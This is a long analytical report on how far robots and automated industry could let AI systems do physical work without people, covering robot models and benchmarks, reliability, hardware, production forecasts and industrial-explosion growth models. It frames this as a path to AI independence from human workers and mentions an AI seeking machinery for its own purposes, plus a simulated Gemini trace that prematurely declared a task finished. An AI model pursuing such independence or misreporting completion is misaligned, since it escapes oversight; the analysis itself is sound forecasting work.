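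If all these checks failed, a contagious pathogen would still take time to spread, which gives public-health agencies a chance to respond. With *R* at 2, an agency that detects an outbreak five rounds of transmission sooner faces about one thirty-second as many new cases. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* therefore recommends better disease surveillance and AI-assisted development of treatments and vaccines alongside screening. Faster laboratories would also help develop these treatments and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver the vaccines.

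## What robots can and cannot do today

Automated laboratories work because engineers arrange everything around the machines. Each plate has the same shape and arrives at the same spot. Car factories have used robots this way for about sixty years, and an arm that welds doors repeats a motion that someone programmed. But much of the work that keeps a society running happens in places nobody has arranged for a machine, such as a flooded basement or a substation with forty-year-old switches. An AI system could operate without human help only if its robots could work in those places too.

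Developers hope to build such robots with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. In 2026, robots running these models can fold laundry and make espresso, but they still fail often enough that someone has to stay nearby.

### From a camera image to a motor command

The start-up Physical Intelligence has published the design of its model π0.7 in detail (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The model receives images from up to four cameras, the current positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". A large network, which Google first trained on pictures and text, interprets the scene. A smaller network then produces the movements by refining random numbers in five passes into the next 50 commands, each of which usually gives a target position for every joint.

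Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so one batch covers a second of movement. A robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new batch based on fresh images, so it can correct its course two or three times a second. For each command, a simple control loop moves every joint to its target.

One second is far too short for a job like cleaning a kitchen, so a slower planning model breaks the job into steps, such as "open the fridge door". That instruction doesn't specify how to grip the handle, so another model can draw a picture of what the cameras should show at the end of the step, and the action model works towards that picture. The system draws a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

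Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a planning model that monitors the room, chooses the steps, passes them to an action model and tracks progress. The planning model can manage jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

A humanoid also needs a fast controller to keep it upright. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a robot in which Google's action model plans arm and hand positions, walking speed and direction for 1.6 seconds at a time. A separate controller turns these plans into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.

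### How the models learn

Most training starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Developers then adjust the model to make the recorded movements more probable. They maximise the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *c*), where π is the probability the model gives to the next batch of movements *a*, given recent camera and joint-sensor readings *o* and the instruction *c*.

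Pure imitation has a weakness, since people make mistakes and do the same job in different ways. If one operator grips a shirt by the collar and another by the hem, a model that averages the two will grip it somewhere useless. To address this, Physical Intelligence labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, the model trained with labels kept improving as the team added poorer recordings, while a version trained without labels could get worse.

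Reinforcement learning lets a robot do better than the demonstrations it learned from. The robot attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Physical Intelligence used this method to train specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, then added recordings of the specialists to the training data for π0.7, its general model. π0.7 matched the specialists on all three tasks, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did.

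Robots can also practise in simulation, where a fall does no damage and thousands of copies can run at once. This works well for walking and balance, but less well for handling cloth, food or cable, because their behaviour on contact is hard to simulate accurately. Companies are therefore collecting large amounts of real-world data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained on more than 100,000 hours (about eleven years) of real-world recordings. Generalist AI, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours.

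### What the best robots can do

Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, which it released in July 2026, show how much success depends on the task. The percentages below come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The researchers fitted Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, with two kinds of five-fingered hand. The Franka Duo has two arms, each with a simple two-fingered gripper.

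| Robot | Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3 |
| Apollo | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4 |
| Apollo | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7 |
| Apollo | Unscrew a light bulb | 92 |
| Apollo | Screw in a light bulb | 36 |
| Apollo | Tie a rubbish bag | 44 |
| Apollo | Use a dustpan | 32 |
| Franka Duo | Pick up and place objects | 74.2 |
| Franka Duo | Insert parts precisely | 89.6 |

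The company ran these tests itself, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to become faster and more precise to match people. Google has since released a faster robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is listed in the bibliography of the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

Physical Intelligence reports that its π0.7 model often succeeds in more than 90 per cent of attempts at tasks in its training data, and in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a new robot. The most informative test compared the model with people at folding shirts using a pair of large, heavy industrial arms. The company had many recordings of smaller, lighter arms folding shirts, but none of these arms doing so. Ten of its most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6 per cent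 of attempts, compared with 80 per cent for π0.7. The operators would probably have improved with practice, and a person using their own hands would hardly ever fail.

Physical Intelligence has released π0.5, an earlier model, for anyone to download, so other laboratories can test it. *TAO-DA* (2026), *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) and *LM-X* (2026) each compared it with the paper's own new model on real robots, with very different results.

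| Test | Robots and tasks | π0.5 (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TAO-DA* | One-armed tasks on a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot | 80.5 | 88.4 |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | Four tasks, some using two small robots together | 65.0 | 78.8 |
| *LM-X* | Seven tasks on four kinds of robot | 36.4 | 73.5 |

Each team had an interest in its own model winning, so the comparisons between models deserve some suspicion. The variation in π0.5's scores is more informative. Its lowest score came on robots chosen because they were rare or absent in the training data of the testers' own model. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the robot, the task and how much extra training the model received. In the AgiBot test, for example, all the models first learned from 9,080 recordings made on that robot.

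Few robot tests are easy for other laboratories to repeat. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a test designed to be easier to repeat, using a cheap standard robot in a box with controlled lighting. One of the seven models tested, a small imitation-learning system called ACT, succeeded in 18 per cent of trials on tasks like those in its training and 8 per cent when the researchers changed the conditions. ACT dates from 2023, so its scores reflect the difficulty of the test more than the abilities of the best current models.

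### New kitchens, new tasks and new bodies

A useful household robot has to work in homes it has never entered, and an AI running a country's infrastructure would need robots that could work in thousands of unfamiliar workplaces. Ai and colleagues tested the robot model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using instructions with three to six steps. π0.7 followed far more of these instructions than its developer's earlier models did.

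Robots find new tasks harder than new rooms. In simulated kitchens, *World Dreamer v5-lite* succeeded in 80.8 per cent of simple tasks it had seen, but only 30.6 per cent of unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills. Xiaomi's model averaged 57.4 per cent overall on the same benchmark, close to *World Dreamer v5-lite*'s 58.1 per cent.

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post on its model of that name, describes a robot attempting a task that was mostly new to it: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Researchers searched the training data and found only two of their own recordings in which a robot had closed an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. After the researchers trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, the robot could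 do the task by itself about as well as it had with coaching.

The coach taught the robot this task using only words, and nobody had to move its arms. A language model could also supply those words. If that worked reliably, an AI system could prepare robots for many new jobs without hiring a teleoperator for each, but only jobs whose individual movements the robot could already make.

Moving a model to a different robot has also become easier. Google says that a smaller version of its model usually needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports success rates of 53.3 and 75.6 per cent in tests on two such robots, compared with 6.7 and 33.3 per cent for the previous version. It also lists unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation.

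### Can a chatbot operate a robot?

General language models know far more about the world than models trained only on robot movements, so researchers have also tried using them to control robots. In October 2025 Andon Labs, which later opened the shop run by an AI agent, published Butter-Bench. It gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner and tested them on the parts of a simple office errand, delivering butter to someone who had requested it. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people operating the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models struggled most with spatial reasoning, even though the robot was simple and had no hands. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

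Anthropic's Project Fetch, from November 2025, tested whether a language model could help people with no robotics experience use a robot dog. Two teams of four employees tried to get the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. It had a particular advantage in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Claude wrote code and gave advice but did not steer the dog. The experiment therefore shows that AI can reduce the expertise needed to use a robot, which could also help malicious users.

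In newer work, language models control robot arms through a few simple software operations, such as finding an object or moving a gripper. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) records each step of Google's Gemini lifting a wooden roller with two simulated arms. One arm's grip was poor, so Gemini opened the gripper and repositioned it. It then chose an impossible position, below the table, and had to correct that too. It also marked the task as finished too soon, but an automatic check rejected this, and it went on to lift the roller. The attempt took 12 calls to the model and 31 movement commands. This was one successful attempt in simulation, but it shows a general model recovering from several errors in a row.

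### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Errors accumulate in long jobs and in factories that nobody can repair. In a test described in *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a humanoid grasped a bottle in all 20 trials but finished the whole task in 12. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 99 per cent per step, a robot would finish a 100-step job about 37 per cent of the time.

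A robot that can recover from errors is much more likely to finish a long task. If it notices and corrects a share *r* of its errors, its chance of getting past each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. For 100 steps, this gives the following results.

| Success at first attempt, per step | Share of errors corrected | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | Half | 61% |
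| 99% | Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% |
| 99.9% | Nine in ten | 99% |

Correcting 90% of its errors helps a robot as much as making 90% fewer. Correcting them may be easier, since a dropped towel can stay on the floor until the robot picks it up, but the robot first has to detect the error. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says Google's planning model now checks live video for failures instead of still pictures, so it can catch a spill as it happens.

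A robot cannot retry after some errors, such as dropping a glass or cutting the wrong cable. Other errors recur for the same reason each time. If the robot cannot see a transparent lid, trying again will not help. The formula overstates the robot's chances in such cases because it treats errors as independent.

A company can pay people to deal with the remaining failures. A robot that takes one step every ten seconds takes 2,880 steps in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeded at 99 per cent of them, it would need help about 29 times. If it also corrected nine in ten of its own errors, it would need help about three times, and one attendant could look after several robots. An AI system with no human attendants would need other robots to handle those failures, including kinds that no robot had encountered before.

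Robots have often taken longer to become reliable than their working prototypes suggested. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

### Hands, touch and control

Robots might fail because of their bodies or the software controlling them. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, blames their bodies and the data used to train them. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them and prepare the recordings. Telephone companies, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal people need to understand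 speech. Engineers have no comparable method for recording and preparing touch data.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Figure and Tesla, two American companies that build humanoids, have been training robots on videos of people at work. These videos show how fingers move but not how hard they press. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, which still relies on suction cups and simple grippers.

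Brooks's evidence includes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that humanoids will need a better sense of touch than any yet built. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He mentions in the essay that his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

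Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robot bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled machines in the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. He thinks robots have lacked a competent controller, and that simple hardware will be able to do a lot once AI can provide one. Factories could also stop designing work for human hands, for example by fixing a drill directly to a robot arm.

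Binder's examples are good evidence that much skilled work does not require human-like hands, but weaker evidence that it does not require touch. Someone who uses a split hook feels the pull of the cable through the harness, and often has a natural hand as well. Surgical robots work with instruments made for a narrow set of operations, in a room full of staff. Human intelligence was also not always enough when Physical Intelligence's operators controlled unfamiliar arms, since they failed in about a fifth of their attempts. Practice might have prevented these failures, but so might better hardware.

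Brooks's match example is also ambiguous evidence. The woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the test did not remove all touch. But losing sensation in her fingertips only slowed her down, and she still lit the match. An AI system with plenty of cheap robots could make up for slow work in many jobs by using four robots in place of one. This would not help where the task itself requires speed, such as catching something that is about to fall.

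Results since the essay appeared support Binder's view for work that simple grippers can do. Brooks cited a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson as examples of what robots could not do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence said that its latest model had, after extra training, solved a series of difficult tasks in a "Robot Olympics" inspired by that list. The model π0.7 can now do some of them without task-specific training, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. The robots had two-fingered grippers, and the model used camera images and joint positions but no touch sensors.

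Google's results with five-fingered hands are closer to what Brooks expected. Apollo succeeded in 92 per cent of trials when unscrewing a bulb but in only 36 per cent when screwing one in. Touch may explain the difference, because a person can feel when the thread catches and a camera may not show it. Alignment may also contribute, since it must be more accurate when putting a bulb in than when taking it out.

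Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks predicts how far current training methods will get, while Binder asks what would follow if AI could do all the mental work that people do, though he says current systems are not close to that. They disagree about whether such an AI could compensate for poor touch with better vision, planning and patience. An inexpensive test would be to have skilled operators practise controlling today's robots for months, then record which jobs they still could not do. Even a perfect AI controller would probably struggle with those jobs until someone improved the hardware.

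### Batteries, repairs and paid work

A person can work a full shift on breakfast and lunch, but some humanoid robots run for only a few hours on a battery. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, lists about two hours for its small G1, and Apptronik lists about four hours for an earlier version of Apollo. Neither figure comes from an independent test under heavy load. Short battery life is manageable in a factory, where a robot can plug itself in or change its own battery, as a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech does. At a remote mine or a damaged power line, someone has to bring electricity to the robot.

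Robots are hard to keep in repair because worn parts do not heal as human skin does. The robotics company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours of operation, or about 31 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often.

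As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day and broke down from wear every 100 hours of work, the fleet would have 200 breakdowns a day. At two hours per repair, this would keep 50 technicians busy for eight hours a day. Robots might eventually do the repairs, but they are currently worst at varied, delicate work such as finding a fault inside another machine and replacing a small part.

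Some robots with general-purpose models already do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Physical Intelligence model ran a robot at a commercial laundry without help 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, the robot would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. In a warehouse, the same model packaged 165 items an hour. Agility Robotics said in late 2025 that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

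Humanoids are often slower than the people they might replace. A UBTech executive told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that the company's factory model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. An employer could still find that worthwhile if the robot is cheap enough and works through the night. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, predicted in 2025 that humanoids were only a few years from wide use, according to *Scientific American*, though his company sells the computers that run them.

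Most humanoids are still not used for productive work. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. As of July 2026, Google was offering its main action model only to early-access partners. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported more than 100 trusted testers. It also noted that the United States had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, which could leave American software with fewer robots to run on.

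Much simpler robots do most of the paid work. Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, many of which carry shelves across a flat floor to people who pick out the goods. Lee argues that such machines will remain the better choice for most tasks, because a cheap, durable robot can do 90 per cent of the job if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Companies that automate this way still need workers, but get more output from each one.

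## How fast robots and automated industry could multiply

Robots that could do every manual job would change little until factories had made millions of them. A company can copy a program onto thousands of computers in a day, but each robot needs its own motors, gears and battery, and someone has to put them together. The speed of robot production therefore limits how soon AI systems could stop depending on human workers, however intelligent the systems became.

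### Production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, estimated how many robots the world makes and how fast that number is growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
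| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued until 2031, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière distrust this projection because going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because purchases for research or publicity reveal little about future demand for useful humanoids. They still give the trend some weight, since manufacturers have hardly begun to automate their production lines. But they give more weight to quadrupeds, which customers already use for inspection and security, and which now cost as little as $1,600.

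Humanoid robot output has continued to grow fast. The market research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations in 2025 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, about as many as were installed in all of 2025, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

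Other firms' counts for 2025 differ. Omdia's is about 13,000, according to Ngo (2026) in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, and IDC's is 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Manufacturers also disagree about what a humanoid is. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots that have a human-like torso but move on wheels, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

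The number of humanoids bought has changed more than the reasons for buying them. In the first half of 2026, about a third went to entertainment and another 27 per cent to research and recording training data. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 18 per cent, although Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car-making would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, which says that "industrial and commercial applications" accounted for more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half, but that category could include robots that greet visitors in shopping centres.

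AgiBot reports faster progress in factories. In the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the company says its first factory workstation took about four months to start work and later copies took one or two weeks. It also expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but by Counterpoint's figures it shipped about 14,000 in the first nine months. To reach its target, AgiBot would have to ship more humanoids in the last quarter than the whole industry did in the third, unless the target includes other kinds of robot.

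The industrial robots that do most factory work are multiplying much more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double in about ten years.

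### What a sudden surge in demand could do

Existing trends may be a poor guide to what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so Denain and Rivière looked at products for which demand had surged. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means that output doubles in a year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
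| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

In the cases judged most comparable, the growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. A similar change would shorten the doubling time to five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. It is hard to say whether these estimates are too cautious. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, but wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

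Any surge in production would start slowly because companies would need new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes more than two years, though a company could convert an existing car factory in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would need about 40,000 workers to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

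The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids use the entire supply. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison. Reducer makers can expand, since their work does not require the extreme precision of chip-making, but a hand with many motorised joints could triple the number of reducers per robot.

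Denain and Rivière take into account both factories and reducers to estimate how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Without such a surge, IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 for 2030.

Ten million humanoids a year would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the robots built in a year would do the work of 40 million people. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers and workers run the factories throughout. They leave aside the possibility that the robots help build more robots, which could make later growth much faster.

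### Machines that build machines

If robots could do all the work of making robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit output. Each new batch of machines could help to make the next, so production would compound. Rapid growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion. Forethought's note of that name divides it into three stages: AI-directed labour, then factories that run without human workers, and finally nanotechnology, machines small enough to reproduce much faster than factories could. In the second stage, a network of mines, foundries and assembly lines would together make everything in the network, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

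Forethought makes two estimates of how long the number of robots would initially take to double in the second stage. The simpler one compares what a factory produces in a year with the value of its buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital, so they would have needed about two years to double that capital if they had made nothing else. Forethought thinks better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four.

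The other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But that price is for robots made in existing factories, and building new factories in a few weeks would be extremely expensive. Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years to account for these costs, then shortens it to a year or less because AI would replace expensive engineers.

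Both methods give roughly a year, but neither is precise. Forethought calls the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another. The second method also depends on a robot that does not exist, since humanoids in factories are still slower than people.

Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. In many industries, costs halve after output doubles between one and ten times. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and each of the first three took a year, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five years and three months. But Forethought has no trustworthy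 data of this kind for robots, and slower progress in another part of the chain, such as power stations, could hold back the rest.

### How Binder calculates the maximum growth rate

Binder reaches a similar doubling time with much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machining. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced all human labour in his model with robots and computer chips. He then calculated how fast this economy could grow if it put all its output into further growth.

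The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Let *x*ⱼ be the yearly output of industry *j*. To make one unit of output, the industry uses up an amount *a*ᵢⱼ of good *i*, needs an amount *d*ᵢⱼ to replace worn-out equipment, and has an amount *b*ᵢⱼ tied up in its buildings and machines. If every industry grows at a rate *g*, the economy can keep going only if it makes enough of every good *i* for all three purposes:

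*x*ᵢ ≥ Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ + *g b*ᵢⱼ) *x*ⱼ

The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* for which some mix of outputs meets this condition for every good. Solving for *g* also gives that mix. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, the mix is mostly construction, machinery, metals and electrical equipment, with almost no consumer goods.

The principle is easier to see in an economy with only one good, machinery, which makes more machinery. Suppose that capital yields 0.8 of its own value in new machinery each year and loses 0.1 to wear. It then grows at a rate of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. If the new machines go to work at once, the capital doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about 0.99 years. (In the formula, *b* is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and *d* is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so 1 = 0.125 + 1.25*g*.)

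In reality people would consume part of the output, and new machinery would take time to install. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 0.8*s*·e^(−*g*τ) − 0.1. The exponential appears because the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. The table shows the doubling time in years.

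| Share reinvested | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Three-quarters | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Half | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| One quarter | 6.9 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

If owners reinvested only an eighth of output, the new machinery would just replace what wore out and the economy would not grow. Binder says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, faster than the 28 months in this example. This is probably because he takes half of the output left after repairs.

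His more technical account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, models 398 industries and allows for costlier mining, a one-month delay for equipment and a six-month delay for buildings. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. With a moderate amount of consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. Data from other industrial countries give similar results.

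These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Binder expects the change from today's American economy to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Binder's calculation starts from AI that can do all human mental work at a competitive cost, so he does not claim that an industrial explosion is about to happen. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair summary because most of the uncertainty lies in the assumptions.

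The most demanding assumption is that machines could do all the physical work. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, Binder looks at the jobs that a self-reproducing economy would need and finds that just over half of the tasks would disappear or could be done remotely. Another 6 per cent consist of operating vehicles and other machines, and 8 per cent of looking or measuring. The remaining third require movement and skilled hands. Half of this manual work is in factory jobs, 32 per cent in outdoor jobs such as construction, and 18 per cent in maintenance and repair.

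His case is strongest for factories, where engineers can redesign the work to suit the machines. He finds an exception even there: workers still fit bundles of flexible cable almost entirely by hand, and both cars and robots need these cables. He admits that he has not examined construction tasks one by one, and relies on a general impression that the work is coarse and the pieces are large. Repair is harder still, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

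Slow or expensive robots would slow growth much less than robots that cannot do a job at all. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the fully automated economy that even when Binder assumes both are ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years at current working hours. A robot that works half as fast as a person is roughly equivalent to one that costs twice as much. The cost of computing is less certain because Binder bases it on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. He agrees that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects those costs to fall quickly.

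He also assumes that industry keeps using its 2017 methods. This makes the estimate too low in one respect, since those methods suit human workers and an automated factory would be designed differently. The calculation is also less detailed than its 402 industries suggest, because data on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broader groups, and each industry is given its group's average. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small part of the capital, but conceded that such a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger group in the data. A small industry can still hold up a large one if its factories take years to build and nobody else can make its product.

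The one-good example shows that construction delays slow growth but don't prevent it. Binder's figure of six months for buildings is optimistic, since most factories today take one to two years. However, he argues that the average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use much of the material late in the project.

Energy is a more serious constraint. By Binder's estimate, building up four times today's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. An economy running on solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Even that may be too fast for solar power, because the estimate assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little for a reliable supply. A commenter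 on Forethought's note accepted that solar panels currently take about a year to generate the energy needed to make them, but pointed out that duckweed, a water plant, can double much faster. Solar collectors that multiply faster than today's panels are therefore physically possible, but nobody knows how to build them yet.

Demand could also run out. Another reader of Part 1 asked who would want a new car every other day. Demand depends partly on who is in control. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double three or four times before consumers had enough. Consumer demand would not limit production in an arms race, or production by an AI system seeking more machinery for its own purposes.

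Governments could refuse to allow the robots. Binder thinks they would slow the process but not stop it, because a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than one that did not, and "someone would say yes". Binder underestimates how much a single country would need from the others. Few countries have their own chip factories, machine-tool makers and mines, so a small group of exporters could hold back a country that went ahead alone. The exporters would have less influence over the United States or China, which are the countries most likely to go first.

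### If one task in twenty still needs a person

Binder thinks that if machines could do nearly every task, the few left to people would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. He expects that machines would be doing the remaining tasks by then.

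The arithmetic is right if the remaining work is in one place and anyone can do it. But if that work is repairs, it is scattered across thousands of sites and divided among many trades. A plant may need an electrician for two hours on Monday and a pipefitter for one hour on Thursday. Those workers spend part of their time travelling, and the machines may stand idle until they arrive. Many of the people freed from other jobs would also need long training to do this work.

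If people must do a share *h* of the work, output can grow by at most a factor of *u* / [*h*(1 + *t*)], where *u* is the share of the workforce able to do that work and *t* is the hours lost to travel and waiting for each hour worked. Binder's case has *h* = 0.05, *u* = 1 and *t* = 0, which gives 20. If only half of the workforce can do the job and each hour of work requires another hour of travel, the limit falls to five. The value of *h* is realistic, since by Binder's numbers the manual part of maintenance and repair jobs makes up about 6 per cent of all tasks.

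A stage of production that hardly matters at first can also end up limiting the whole chain as the other stages expand. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, which concerns the automation of remote work, points out that goods pass through many stages, and that people are harder to replace in some than in others. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky made a similar concession about his own forecasts of explosive growth, saying it was plausible that the last 1 per cent of things AI could not do quickly would hold back progress and lead to dramatically less growth.

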